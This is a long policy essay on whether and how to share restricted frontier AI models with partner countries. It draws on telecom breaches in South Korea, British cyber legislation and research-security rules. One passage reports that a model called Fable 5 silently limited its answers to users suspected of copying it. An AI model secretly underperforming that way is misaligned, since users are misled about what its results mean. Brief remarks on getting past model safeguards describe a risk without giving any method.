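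SK Telecom disclosed in April 2025 that hackers had taken data from the system that authenticates its subscribers' phones. The science ministry and private experts checked all 42,605 of the company's servers and found 33 types of malware on 28 of them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025). Their final results, released on 4 July, showed that the hackers took 9.82 gigabytes, including nearly 27 million subscriber identification numbers, which covered practically every customer. The privacy commission counted 23,244,649 affected users, about half the country's population.

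The hackers first got into SK Telecom's network on 6 August 2021, through a management server connected to the internet. The server held unencrypted passwords that let them into the subscriber system. Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025) reports the commission's other findings. SK Telecom ran its internet-facing, management and core systems as a single network. It left 26 million SIM authentication keys unencrypted, although its two rivals had encrypted theirs for more than a decade. In November 2016 it installed an operating system with a flaw for which a patch had already been published, but it did not apply the patch until April 2025.

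The company also missed a chance to catch the hackers in February 2022, when a server restarted abnormally. Staff checked only one of the server's six logs and did not tell the authorities. The other five would have revealed the malware, according to the vice minister who presented the findings. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had cloned customers' SIM cards, but they could not rule out earlier thefts because the company had no logs covering a span of two and a half years.

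The commission fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won, or $97 million, according to Claims Journal's *Korea’s Cyber Regulator Slaps Hefty Fine on SK Telecom* (2025). The fine was the commission's largest to date, and SK Telecom has challenged it in court. The ministry also planned to refer the company for criminal investigation because it had broken an order to preserve evidence, according to MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025). American officials objected to SK Telecom in June 2026, reportedly because of its suspected ties to China, not this breach.

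### Whom a strict condition would exclude

If a provider had refused access in mid-2026 to any operator with a serious breach in the previous three years, it would have excluded SK Telecom and KT, two of South Korea's three big mobile carriers, and possibly the third, LG Uplus. British operators would have fared no better. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* cites an independent report that 95 per cent of the country's critical infrastructure organisations had a data breach in 2024.

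Some of the companies hit by a series of prominent British breaches had probably done most things right. Jen Ellis, an expert witness, told MPs that all of them had been investing in security, and that determined attackers keep trying until they succeed (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (First sitting) Debate*).

The condition would also reward operators that conceal breaches. KT discovered in March 2024 that its servers were infected and did not report it. In April 2025, while the authorities were checking whether SK Telecom's malware had spread to other carriers, KT deleted logs from 10 servers. It later told the privacy commission that it had no data about the infected machines, but forensic work showed that this was false. LG Uplus reinstalled or scrapped the affected servers before the commission's investigation. Under a three-year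 rule, KT would have had a clean record in the summer of 2025, while SK Telecom, which had admitted its breach, would have been shut out. A better condition would consider how quickly an operator reported a breach and whether it kept the evidence.

Excluding the weakest operators from access to models like Mythos may harm them less than it seems. SK Telecom did not need Mythos to find a flaw that could have been patched since 2016, or to notice that its passwords were unencrypted. Commercial antivirus software had been able to detect attacks on that flaw since 2020. An operator with such basic weaknesses can do a lot with ordinary tools and models already on sale. Stronger models matter more once it has fixed the known flaws, because attackers then have to find new ones. In the meantime, a national agency could scan the operator's code and give it only the results.

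### What the Five Eyes agencies asked for

Much of SK Telecom's failure reads like a checklist that the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies published on 22 June 2026. In their joint statement, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. They asked the leaders of organisations to take five steps:

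- disconnect or isolate systems that do not need to be reachable from outside
- install repairs faster, especially on operational systems with long update cycles
- deal with old systems that their makers no longer support
- limit who can reach critical systems, and require strong logins
- rehearse the response to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen

The agencies admitted that none of this was new. The more demanding part of their statement is that "it is not enough to have controls", and that leaders must be confident the controls will work in a real incident. A provider also needs to know whether a partner's controls will work in a real incident.

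The agencies also told organisations to use AI for defence, since attackers already use it. The NSA and CISA signed this advice ten days into the American order that barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Daily Aus' *Five nations have issued a joint warning on advanced AI* reports both events without calling them inconsistent. They were not quite inconsistent, because other strong models remained available. The next day, New Zealand's NCSC announced in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that it was using frontier models to advise the country's organisations, but it did not name the models. An Australian power company that took the advice, however, could not have used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the two models that most worried Washington.

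### Britain's unfinished Bill

Advice is not binding, so a provider will look for laws that are. Since 2018, British regulations have imposed security duties on operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and twelve regulators enforce them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these duties to large data centres, companies that manage other companies' IT, and companies that control large amounts of electrical load. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers. As an example of a supplier attack, the government cites the June 2024 cyberattack on a company that ran pathology tests for the health service, which led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. A provider should welcome these additions, because one IT contractor may hold logins for a hundred customers. However,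 the Bill's list of sectors does not include government departments, and a partner's ministries are among the most likely users of a restricted model.

The Bill's change to incident reporting matters most for shared AI. Operators currently have to report an incident only if it significantly disrupts their service, so they don't have to report a spy who copies a list of flaws without disrupting anything. Under the Bill, they would also have to report breaches that could have a significant impact, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. They would notify the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) at the same time. Data centres and IT providers would also have to tell affected customers, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). None of this obliges anyone to tell an American developer. In October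 the government moved to restrict the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That would include the United States but not Japan or South Korea.

Under amendments the government published in August, ministers could also order a company in a critical sector to stop buying from a high-risk supplier or to remove its equipment. The Record's *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* reports that the government would have to name the company but not the supplier, and could forbid the company to discuss the order. An annual report to Parliament would give the number of orders and the sectors affected. A foreign government could see from this that ministers were using the power, but it would have to ask in confidence which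 suppliers they had blocked.

The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December. Most of its duties also need further regulations, and ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a site for compliance staff, does not expect them to have real effect until about 2028. For now, a provider assessing Britain would mostly have to rely on the 2018 rules.

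Ministers are wary of regulating AI developers. Some MPs want a dedicated AI safety law, but Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds warned on 6 December that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it forced developers to accept independent tests, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Security duties on power and water companies carry much less of that risk and may even help a country's case for access.

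### Who is responsible in South Korea

Since 2024, South Korea has required communications companies to report security incidents within 24 hours, but its rules are scattered. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the law firm Lee & Ko, describes separate laws for communications networks, personal data, finance and critical infrastructure, while the NIS, the main spy agency, sets the standards for the public sector. Several laws often apply to one incident. In SK Telecom's case, the science ministry investigated the network and the privacy commission imposed the fine.

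AI security adds another layer of oversight, with the National Security Office in overall charge since March 2025 and the NIS coordinating. Later that year, *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, a CSIS paper by Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim, found that the ministries' own roles were still ambiguous. A provider that finds a stolen login at a Seoul bank could reasonably be unsure whether to call KISA, the NIS or a financial regulator.

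Under the Bill, the NCSC would receive every report, so providers would know where to send them, even though Britain's system of twelve regulators looks just as confusing.

In July 2026 South Korea was still writing a new national cybersecurity strategy, due within the year. The strategy is expected to widen the government's investigative powers, require companies to disclose attacks and punish those that do not, which would respond directly to conduct like KT's. The privacy commission separately wants to make it a crime to tamper with evidence before an investigation begins, since current law covers only tampering during one.

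Garcia, who works at the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, worries that stricter rules would clash with the Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026, which treats mandatory minimum standards as a burden on companies. Garcia recommends that Seoul lean towards measures such as calculating what attacks cost companies, so that they invest in security out of self-interest. That could increase investment, but it seems unlikely to persuade a company to admit a breach that nobody else has noticed. If Washington wants evidence about its partners' networks, it may have to accept that those countries will impose the kind of rules it does not want for American companies.

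### Certificates, inspections and tests

KT was certified under South Korea's ISMS-P scheme, which sets a standard for managing information security and personal data. The certificate covered some of KT's IT services but not its telephone network, where the fake femtocells operated, and the commission has recommended that KT extend it. A provider that receives a partner's certificates should therefore ask which systems the assessors examined and when. In December 2025, after breaches at several certified firms, the government was preparing to tighten the scheme and make it in effect mandatory for telecom operators' key personal-data systems, according to MLex's *SK Telecom* (2025).

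Garcia cites scholars who argue that checklists of minimum standards soon go out of date and encourage companies to comply instead of improving. That criticism is fair when the threat is a skilled spy service, but even an outdated checklist, honestly applied, would have caught SK Telecom's unencrypted keys and missing patches.

Inspections can also miss an intruder because they check only a sample of machines. An inspector who had picked 500 of SK Telecom's 42,605 servers at random would have had only about a 28 per cent chance of including any of the 28 infected ones. A 95 per cent chance would have required checking about 4,300 servers, a tenth of the total. The inspector would also have had to recognise the malware, most of which was designed to get around normal logins and network monitoring. A sensible inspector would start with the most important machines, and that would have worked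 at SK Telecom because the subscriber system was infected.

In a penetration test, independent specialists try to break in with the owner's permission. Testers at SK Telecom could probably have followed the hackers' route from the internet to the subscriber system fairly quickly. If testers get in, a route exists, but if they fail, they may have missed one in the time they had. Either way, the result doesn't show whether an intruder is already inside. A provider would learn most from the results of a series of tests, including failed ones, and the date on which the operator fixed each problem.

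Recovery plans also need scrutiny. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that an "AI-enabled" attack had hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and some of its services were still offline a week later. An operator that cannot restart its systems quickly will hesitate to disconnect them while an intruder is inside, which can put whatever a provider has shared at risk. A partner could report how long each major operator took to restore its systems from backups in its last full rehearsal.

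Investigators need logs to determine whether an intruder took anything, but logs are also the easiest evidence to lose. The commission could not establish what had happened on 38 of KT's infected servers because the relevant network logs were unavailable. A partner could require operators that use restricted models to keep several years of logs where their own administrators cannot alter them, and an outside auditor could check compliance in an afternoon.

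## Sensitive research in universities and companies

Universities are harder to secure than a power company, which can isolate its control systems and restrict access to its logs. They recruit students from abroad, publish their results and expect most of their young researchers to leave within a few years. But many of the people who could make good use of a restricted AI model work in universities, so a partner country has to show that it can protect a few projects there while keeping other research open.

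### One project at KAIST

Suppose the South Korean power company asks a professor at KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university, to build an AI system that finds flaws in substation software. The professor's group includes a Chinese doctoral student and wants to work with a laboratory in Germany.

Someone first has to decide whether the project is sensitive. KAIST lists four classes of protected technology: national core technologies, strategic goods and technologies with military uses, nuclear technologies, and defence industry technologies. POSTECH, another Korean science university, also restricts projects to develop technology in Korea that other countries will not transfer. A Korean project to build a substitute for Mythos would fit that category well. The professor's project fits less clearly, but POSTECH's research security committee can also restrict projects that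 no category covers.

Until August 2026, South Korea classed state-funded research projects as either "security" projects, which had strict rules, or "general" projects, which had almost no protection. Jang Hang-bae, who teaches industrial security at Chung-Ang University, explains in *A New Turning Point for Research Security Systems* (2026) that the revised enforcement decree of the national research law, in force since 20 August, adds a middle category of "sensitive" projects, where the aim is to stop leaks while leaving research fairly open. The professor's project probably belongs there. Universities that receive more than 30 billion won a year (about $22 million) from the state must also appoint a security officer and run a security council.

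A provider could ask KAIST how often its reviewers have moved a project to a higher category than the one the researcher chose. If the reviewers have never done so, they are probably approving researchers' choices without really checking them.

The next check is on partners and funders. The Asia Business Daily's *Responding to Risks in International Joint Research* reports that in April 2026 the ministry opened a Research Security Center, run by KAIST and Chung-Ang, to help universities verify foreign collaborators, and that KAIST is building an AI-based risk assessment. The government also plans to review partners in large or sensitive international projects before work begins, according to Digital Today. A reviewer of the German laboratory would want to know who funds it, whether it works with armed forces, and which of its other partners would see the results.

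Such a check can miss a problem inside the university. In 2017 a KAIST professor who was also a dean in its cooperation programme with a university in Chongqing became a candidate for the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state scheme for recruiting scientists abroad. The Asia Business Daily's *The Blind Spot of Technology Leakage, Universities and Public Research Institutes* reports the professor's arrest for passing self-driving car technology to China. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a two-year prison sentence in 2024. KAIST had chosen the Chongqing partnership itself, so vetting the partner would have told it little, and it needed to know what its professor had been offered.

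Disclosure rules require researchers to report foreign jobs, grants and contracts. A new Korean decree extends reporting to informal contacts and to information that researchers receive from abroad. The rules work only if somebody checks the forms against other records, such as the affiliations researchers list on their papers.

The university must then control who can reach the project's data and computers. In 2021 The Asia Business Daily quoted Jang complaining that universities did not even restrict shared folders or keep usage logs. For the substation project, a separate folder, named accounts on the computing cluster and an expiry date for each visitor's account would cost very little. Deciding whether the Chinese student can join is harder. Excluding the student from one project is less drastic than excluding Chinese students from the group, and the middle category was meant to allow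 that sort of choice.

The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories do both open science and nuclear weapons work, relies more on sorting technologies into red, yellow and green categories. If someone from a country the department considers a risk wants access to red technology, both the laboratory and headquarters must review and approve the request. Staff must register official trips abroad and get them approved, and they attend a counterintelligence briefing before visiting sensitive countries.

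Before KAIST transfers technology abroad, it checks whether export controls apply. The researcher sends a description to the university's Technology Commercialization Center, which registers it with the Korea Strategic Trade Institute, a government-backed body. The institute has 15 days to decide whether the technology is strategic, and its decision is valid for two years. If the technology is strategic, KAIST needs a separate export licence. Fifteen days is reasonable for a contract with a foreign company, but an AI researcher who wants to post a finished paper online that evening may be tempted to skip the check.

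When people leave a university, it can close their accounts, take back notebooks and remind them of their secrecy pledges, but it cannot take back a student's training, which was the reason for admitting them. Companies have more at stake and more control. They can check what an employee downloaded in the last weeks, and in some places they can enforce a contract that delays a move to a competitor. California, where the leading American AI developers have their headquarters, does not enforce such contracts, so a researcher there can join a rival immediately, and the old employer can sue only if the researcher takes trade secrets. The United States would therefore have trouble asking South Korea for stricter rules on departing employees than its own developers work under.

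### When teaching a foreign student is an export

The deemed-export rule that affected Anthropic's foreign engineers in June can also require a licence for a conversation with a foreign student in a Boston laboratory. The university has to work out whether the technology is controlled, which country the student counts as coming from, based on citizenship or permanent residence, and whether that country requires a licence. Similar rules apply to American technology abroad. If KAIST received controlled American know-how, explaining it to the Chinese student in Daejeon could count as sending it on to China.

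Universities could hardly operate if the controls on dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses, applied to everything they teach, so there is a large exemption for "fundamental research". It rests on NSDD-189, a Reagan administration directive that is still in force. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* gives the definition as basic and applied research whose results are "ordinarily published and shared broadly within the research community". The controls do not cover technology that arises from such research and that the researchers intend to publish. The exemption generally holds even for nationals of countries of concern.

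A professor in Boston who studies a new way of training small models with a Chinese student, and plans to publish the results, does not need a licence. If a chip company lends the professor confidential designs for the project, showing them to the student may require a licence because the designs are not a result of the research. If the contract also lets the company forbid publication, the project can lose its exemption from licensing. A short review that lets the company remove its own secrets from a draft is normally acceptable.

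The exemption gives security officials a simple rule that most researchers can follow. But it depends on whether researchers intend to publish, not on how dangerous the result is, which has an odd effect on AI research. A group that discovers a reliable way past a model's safeguards can discuss it with its foreign members if it plans to publish. A more cautious group that keeps the method quiet loses the exemption, and if the method falls under a control, the group may need a licence to tell its own foreign students.

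A list of sensitive subjects that includes "AI" covers far too much, because a method for predicting hospital queues can share most of its mathematics with a method for guiding drones. AI results are also unusually easy to transfer. A rival can run published code and weights the day they download them, but would still need a factory to use a paper on turbine blades. Conditions attached to research grants apply to many graduate students but miss the most valuable secrets, because the most capable models come from companies that publish little about them and do not depend on grants.

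Such conditions also would not have stopped the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained a model on o1's answers, since they did not need to collaborate with an American professor.

### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Canada lists both sensitive research areas and institutions of concern. Since 1 May 2024, anyone seeking a federal grant to advance a sensitive technology must have no affiliation with, or support from, institutions connected to military or state security bodies that could threaten Canada, according to the Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern*. The lists cover 11 research areas, including AI, and roughly 90 Chinese institutions, 11 Iranian and six Russian, according to The Peak's *Feds list over 100 foreign institutions deemed security risks for tech research*. Researchers with a named role in the application sign a statement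 that they comply, and the government promised spot checks.

Canadian researchers and American officials can quickly check Canada's list of research organizations of concern. But a listed institution can route its support through a sister body that is not on the list. In its guidance, the Canadian government acknowledges that unlisted partners may also present risks and encourages universities to check them. The rule also applies only to grant-funded research, so it does not cover projects that private companies pay for.

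Britain vets certain foreigners who want to do postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, they need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they start, and since 21 May 2021 the scheme has included researchers at doctoral level and above as well as students, according to Imperial College London's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. The scheme covers subjects in which knowledge could help develop advanced conventional weapons, weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them, according to the University of Bath's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*.

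The scheme's main strength is that officials can use intelligence that no university has. However, they check each person only once, before the work begins. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan, South Korea and several other countries are exempt, whoever funds them. FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* states that the scheme applies only to employers that also hold a licence to sponsor students. A private AI laboratory without that licence could hire the same researcher for the same work with no certificate.

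The European Union has little power to direct universities, so it issues recommendations. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024) treats openness, international cooperation and academic freedom as central to good research but warns of growing exposure to foreign influence. It does not bind governments. The European Commission's first monitoring report, published in February 2026, found growing awareness but wide differences in how developed policies are, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils first science diplomacy strategy as research security risks rise* (2026). The planned European Research Area Act may make some of these recommendations law, as SwissCore's *Research security for an open academic system* notes. Until then, a provider would have to assess each member state separately, and the security of a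 project with partners in five of them would be limited by the state with the weakest protections.

For restricted AI, the British approach probably transfers best, because a provider already wants to know exactly who will use the model. It would have to be repeated and also cover citizens and nationals of friendly countries. The Canadian list would also help in checking who pays the users.

### From disclosure to prohibition in the United States

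American funding agencies used to rely mostly on disclosure. Researchers reported foreign ties, and the agency and university agreed on measures to reduce any risk. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science outside medicine, announced that such measures were no longer enough for ties to organisations on US government restricted lists. NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* would bar the use of its funds for research with these organisations or their employees. Senior researchers could not hold a post with a listed organisation or take its money during the grant, and would have to certify this when applying.

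SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* summarises a report in *Science* magazine that the policy would rule out work with nearly all Chinese research institutions. That was somewhat too strong at the time, because Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities were not on the lists in mid-July, according to the Taiwanese news site United Daily News. By 24 July, however, the Pentagon had added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its list, according to the University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* (2026).

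NSF published a revised draft in October. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, welcomed two changes: the ban now refers to named lists, and researchers can still attend international conferences where people exchange information openly. A much broader proposal from the White House budget office would bar federal funding for research collaborations with whole countries of concern, including China. Congress has blocked the office from finalising it until 11 December, and NSF says it will wait for the result before making related changes (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*). McKenzie (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, that research organisations still worry the NSF ban will complicate compliance and discourage useful joint work.

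In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. By October the audits had produced more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). That is fewer than three per university, and the number is a poor measure of security. Virginia Tech told the Pentagon that its active work with Shandong University, one of the flagged relationships, had ended in 2019. It also brought forward the closure of a joint undergraduate programme that had already stopped admitting students. Some terminations were precautionary and involved organisations that were not on the list, according to the Pentagon statement reposted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*.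 Nobody has reported how many leaks, if any, the audits found.

### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

The United States had tried to address the same problem through criminal law. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. Many of the academics it charged were accused of other offenses, usually failing to tell a university or funding agency about a Chinese post or grant.

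The department never published a complete list of cases, so *MIT Technology Review* compiled one from court records in 2021. It found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open, and only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act.

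Several of the best-known prosecutions of academics failed. Prosecutors arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the charges a year later, after learning more about what the Energy Department had required him to disclose. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021 after a jury could not agree on a verdict. A jury convicted Feng Tao of the University of Kansas on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three of them, and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.

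Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, was convicted of lying about his Chinese funding. Korea University uses his case to train its researchers, and lists the sentence as two days in prison, two years of supervised release with six months of home confinement, a fine and restitution. The sentence was light for such a famous conviction, though Lieber also lost his career at Harvard.

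The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then its head of national security, said that grouping the cases under one label had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also said he believed genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, tried to measure the effect on scientists. It surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities, mostly during the initiative's last months. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. Anxious people may have been more likely to respond,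 so the percentages could be too high for the whole group. Even so, several hundred established scientists reported fear, a large number given how few people the initiative convicted.

"Caught in the Crossfire", a 2023 study of Chinese-American scientists, tracked moves using the institutions that authors with Chinese names listed on their papers. By this measure, departures of these scientists from the United States rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, and the share going to China rose from 48 to 67 per cent. The rise steepened after 2018, when the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative against economic espionage, but the initiative cannot explain all of it. Departures were already rising before then, China was offering good salaries and laboratories, and the pandemic disrupted travel and visas.

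A study by Ruixue Jia and colleagues has a better comparison group. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research, also investigated grant holders' foreign ties. Jia and colleagues followed more than 113,000 American scientists and compared those who had collaborated with scientists in China with those who had collaborated with scientists in other countries. The output of the China collaborators fell relative to that of the others, especially when weighted by citations. Both groups faced the pandemic, although travel to China was closed for longer.

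### What openness is worth, and the reply

The first drawback of closing research is the loss of researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A policy that drives away researchers of Chinese origin would therefore damage the capability it was meant to protect.

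Openness also exposes mistakes sooner. In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature, which would have been among the most valuable discoveries in decades. Because the recipe was public, laboratories in several countries made the material and within about a month had traced the odd measurements largely to an impurity. If officials had classified the recipe as a strategic technology, an understandable reaction, South Korea might have spent years protecting a material that did not work as claimed.

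Some research depends on partners abroad. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* describes an Italian engineer whose drug-delivery particles nobody else sells, and trials of treatments for rare diseases that cannot find enough patients in one country. It reports, from internal NIH data, that grants with foreign components averaged 2,040 a year in 2022 to 2024 and were 38 per cent lower, at about 1,260, in 2025 and 2026. Security was only one motive, since the administration was cutting research widely. But at the National Institute on Ageing, grants with a foreign component fell 49 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for domestic grants.

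In a recent study, Kwon Seok-beom of the Korean university KAIST also concluded that American controls on dual-use research placed a disproportionate burden on American science for limited gains in security, according to Herald Business. Such a study is likely to identify the burdens more clearly than the benefits, because prevented leaks are harder to count.

In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and was opening a new one about every 12 hours. Investigations don't prove theft, but research isn't necessarily safe when prosecutions fail, because a professor can do a lot of harm through a lawful contract while breaking only a disclosure rule. Security officials' best example of what happens without enforceable conditions is the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The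 Economist notes that it refused to give investigators tracing the origins of covid the records of research that American taxpayers had helped fund. In April 2024 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, briefed the leaders of the country's main research universities on the threat.

Democrats and Republicans in Washington share this concern. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee on China, said at a hearing that American research on "sensitive AI" must not be turned into a weapon by China's army.

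Scientists who break the newer rules usually lose a grant or a place, whereas those prosecuted under the China Initiative could go to prison. The effects of the newer rules are still large. Britain refused 1,104 scientists and postgraduates under its vetting scheme in 2022, up from 128 in 2020, according to figures *The Guardian* obtained. The increase was partly because Britain extended the scheme to researchers in 2021. Officials do not explain individual refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these people posed a security risk and how many were refused only because of where they had studied.

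Chinese scholars at listed universities told the Global Times, for its article *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*, that their joint work with American institutions had largely stopped. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, which did not name the scholars, but their claim fits the American evidence. No published study has measured whether the listed universities now learn less about American technology, which would be more useful to know.

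## Trusting whole countries or vetting each user

American grant rules now exclude whole universities, while British officials vet foreign scientists one at a time. A country that shares AI models faces a similar choice. It can give access to everyone in a trusted country, approve organisations individually, offer less trusted partners a weaker model, or allow nearly everyone to use its models and watch for abuse.

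### Rules for whole countries

A country rule is easy to apply because a developer mainly needs to know where its customer is. It can also be predictable. Under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, for example, every government could see its tier. But a customer can quickly get around the rule by registering a company in a friendly country.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies with suspected links to the Chinese military. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list. The sales were legal, and both sellers confirmed them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

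The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that such rules are bound to fail, citing the spyware trade. In 2013 dozens of countries added spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which members coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology. Some states never joined and others enforced the controls loosely, so vendors moved. The council's study of the market from 1992 to 2024 found vendors setting up foreign subsidiaries to get around one country's restrictions. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, used a subsidiary to reach European customers after Israel's export controls hindered it.

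The comparison fits AI buyers better than AI sellers. A small spyware firm can move its office, but the few developers of frontier models cannot easily move their data centres and government contracts. The Singapore sales are also weaker evidence against country rules than they first appear, because the three subsidiaries had well-known Chinese parents and American chip rules already depend on who the ultimate parent is. Applying the same test to models would have caught all three, but not a firm that Alibaba controlled through a loan.

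The Atlantic Council wants to keep export controls. It proposes requiring ownership disclosure from every reseller and customer in the chain, and tracking company officers, who in the spyware trade tend to reappear at new firms. Singapore would still be a hard case because it presents itself as a place that all sides can trust. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened laboratories there while Tencent has expanded its investment. Any rule that treated everyone in Singapore alike would misjudge some users.

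### Approving organisations

A provider that vets organisations can admit a careful hospital in a country it distrusts and refuse a suspect company in a country it trusts. It can also remove one organisation without punishing the others, as Anthropic did with SK Telecom.

The main weakness of vetting each user is that companies apply different rules. OpenAI blocks access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the Financial Times. Google sells in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. Anthropic refuses Chinese companies and the foreign firms they own. A customer that Anthropic rejects can therefore try Google, so the least strict seller effectively sets the standard. OpenAI's approach has already let in API users linked to Alibaba, whom it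 suspended in June over suspected distillation.

A single government list would remove these differences. But The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that the criteria for the White House's list of trusted partners are secret, though companies badly want a place on it. Vetting is also slow. Officials and Anthropic struggled to agree on a couple of hundred organisations in June, and a medium-sized country has thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities. Large organisations will probably be approved first, although small ones often have the worst security.

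### Export-grade models

A provider could instead give a partner limited access. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that countries will receive different versions of the same American systems, with broad access to ordinary models and selective access to the best. Defence exports are a rough precedent, because the United States has sometimes kept its best equipment and sold allies a capable but more controlled alternative. However, a developer can monitor, weaken or withdraw a hosted model at any time, whereas a fighter aircraft changes little after delivery.

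This arrangement appeals to providers because a thief who steals a login to a weak model gains little. It may also be the only way a country with poor safeguards gets any access.

Offering different versions works less well when safeguards are the only difference between them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying system, so whoever gets past Fable's safeguards has something closer to Mythos. A smaller model would be more secure in this respect, but it would also find fewer flaws, and the partner's attackers may be using something better.

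The partner also has to know which version it has, because an openly weaker model is much better for security work than a secretly weakened one. On 11 June Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of copying it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*. If a South Korean power company scans its substation software with such a model and finds nothing, it cannot tell whether the software is sound or the model is restricted.

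### Wide access for defenders

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist, argues for giving these tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious users also get them. Attackers need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to look for all of them, so a tool that searches quickly should help defenders more. Ferren points to open-source software and to bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Both expose weaknesses to attackers, but they have made software safer overall. He would still restrict China's access to advanced chips and try to stop distillation.

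The argument depends on defenders repairing flaws as quickly as they find them. The average time to fix a flaw fell by roughly 47 per cent in 2025 as AI scanning spread, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. With the same reduction, a utility that used to need 60 days would still need about 32, while attackers now often need only hours. Monitoring has limits too, since an intruder may need only one session.

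Wide access makes most sense for abilities that attackers already have. If a model can do something new, briefly restricting access gives the makers of widely used software time to fix their products before access widens.

### What only a state can do

A company that suspects a customer can ask questions, close the account or sue, but no developer's compliance team could investigate the way governments can. Nvidia could stop selling to Megaspeed, but inspecting it took American agents and Singaporean police. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether servers that passed through Malaysia went on to other destinations, contrary to declarations or local rules, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

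A state can also warn a developer about a spy it has found by other means, and one law covers every organisation in the country, including those the developer has never heard of. OpenAI's policy relies on states to some extent, since the places where OpenAI "can enforce protections" presumably have courts that would uphold its contracts.

These powers help the provider only if the partner's law covers what happened. Asking whether a country criminalizes passing on restricted access, and whether its police investigate such cases, would therefore be more useful than asking whether the country as a whole is trustworthy.

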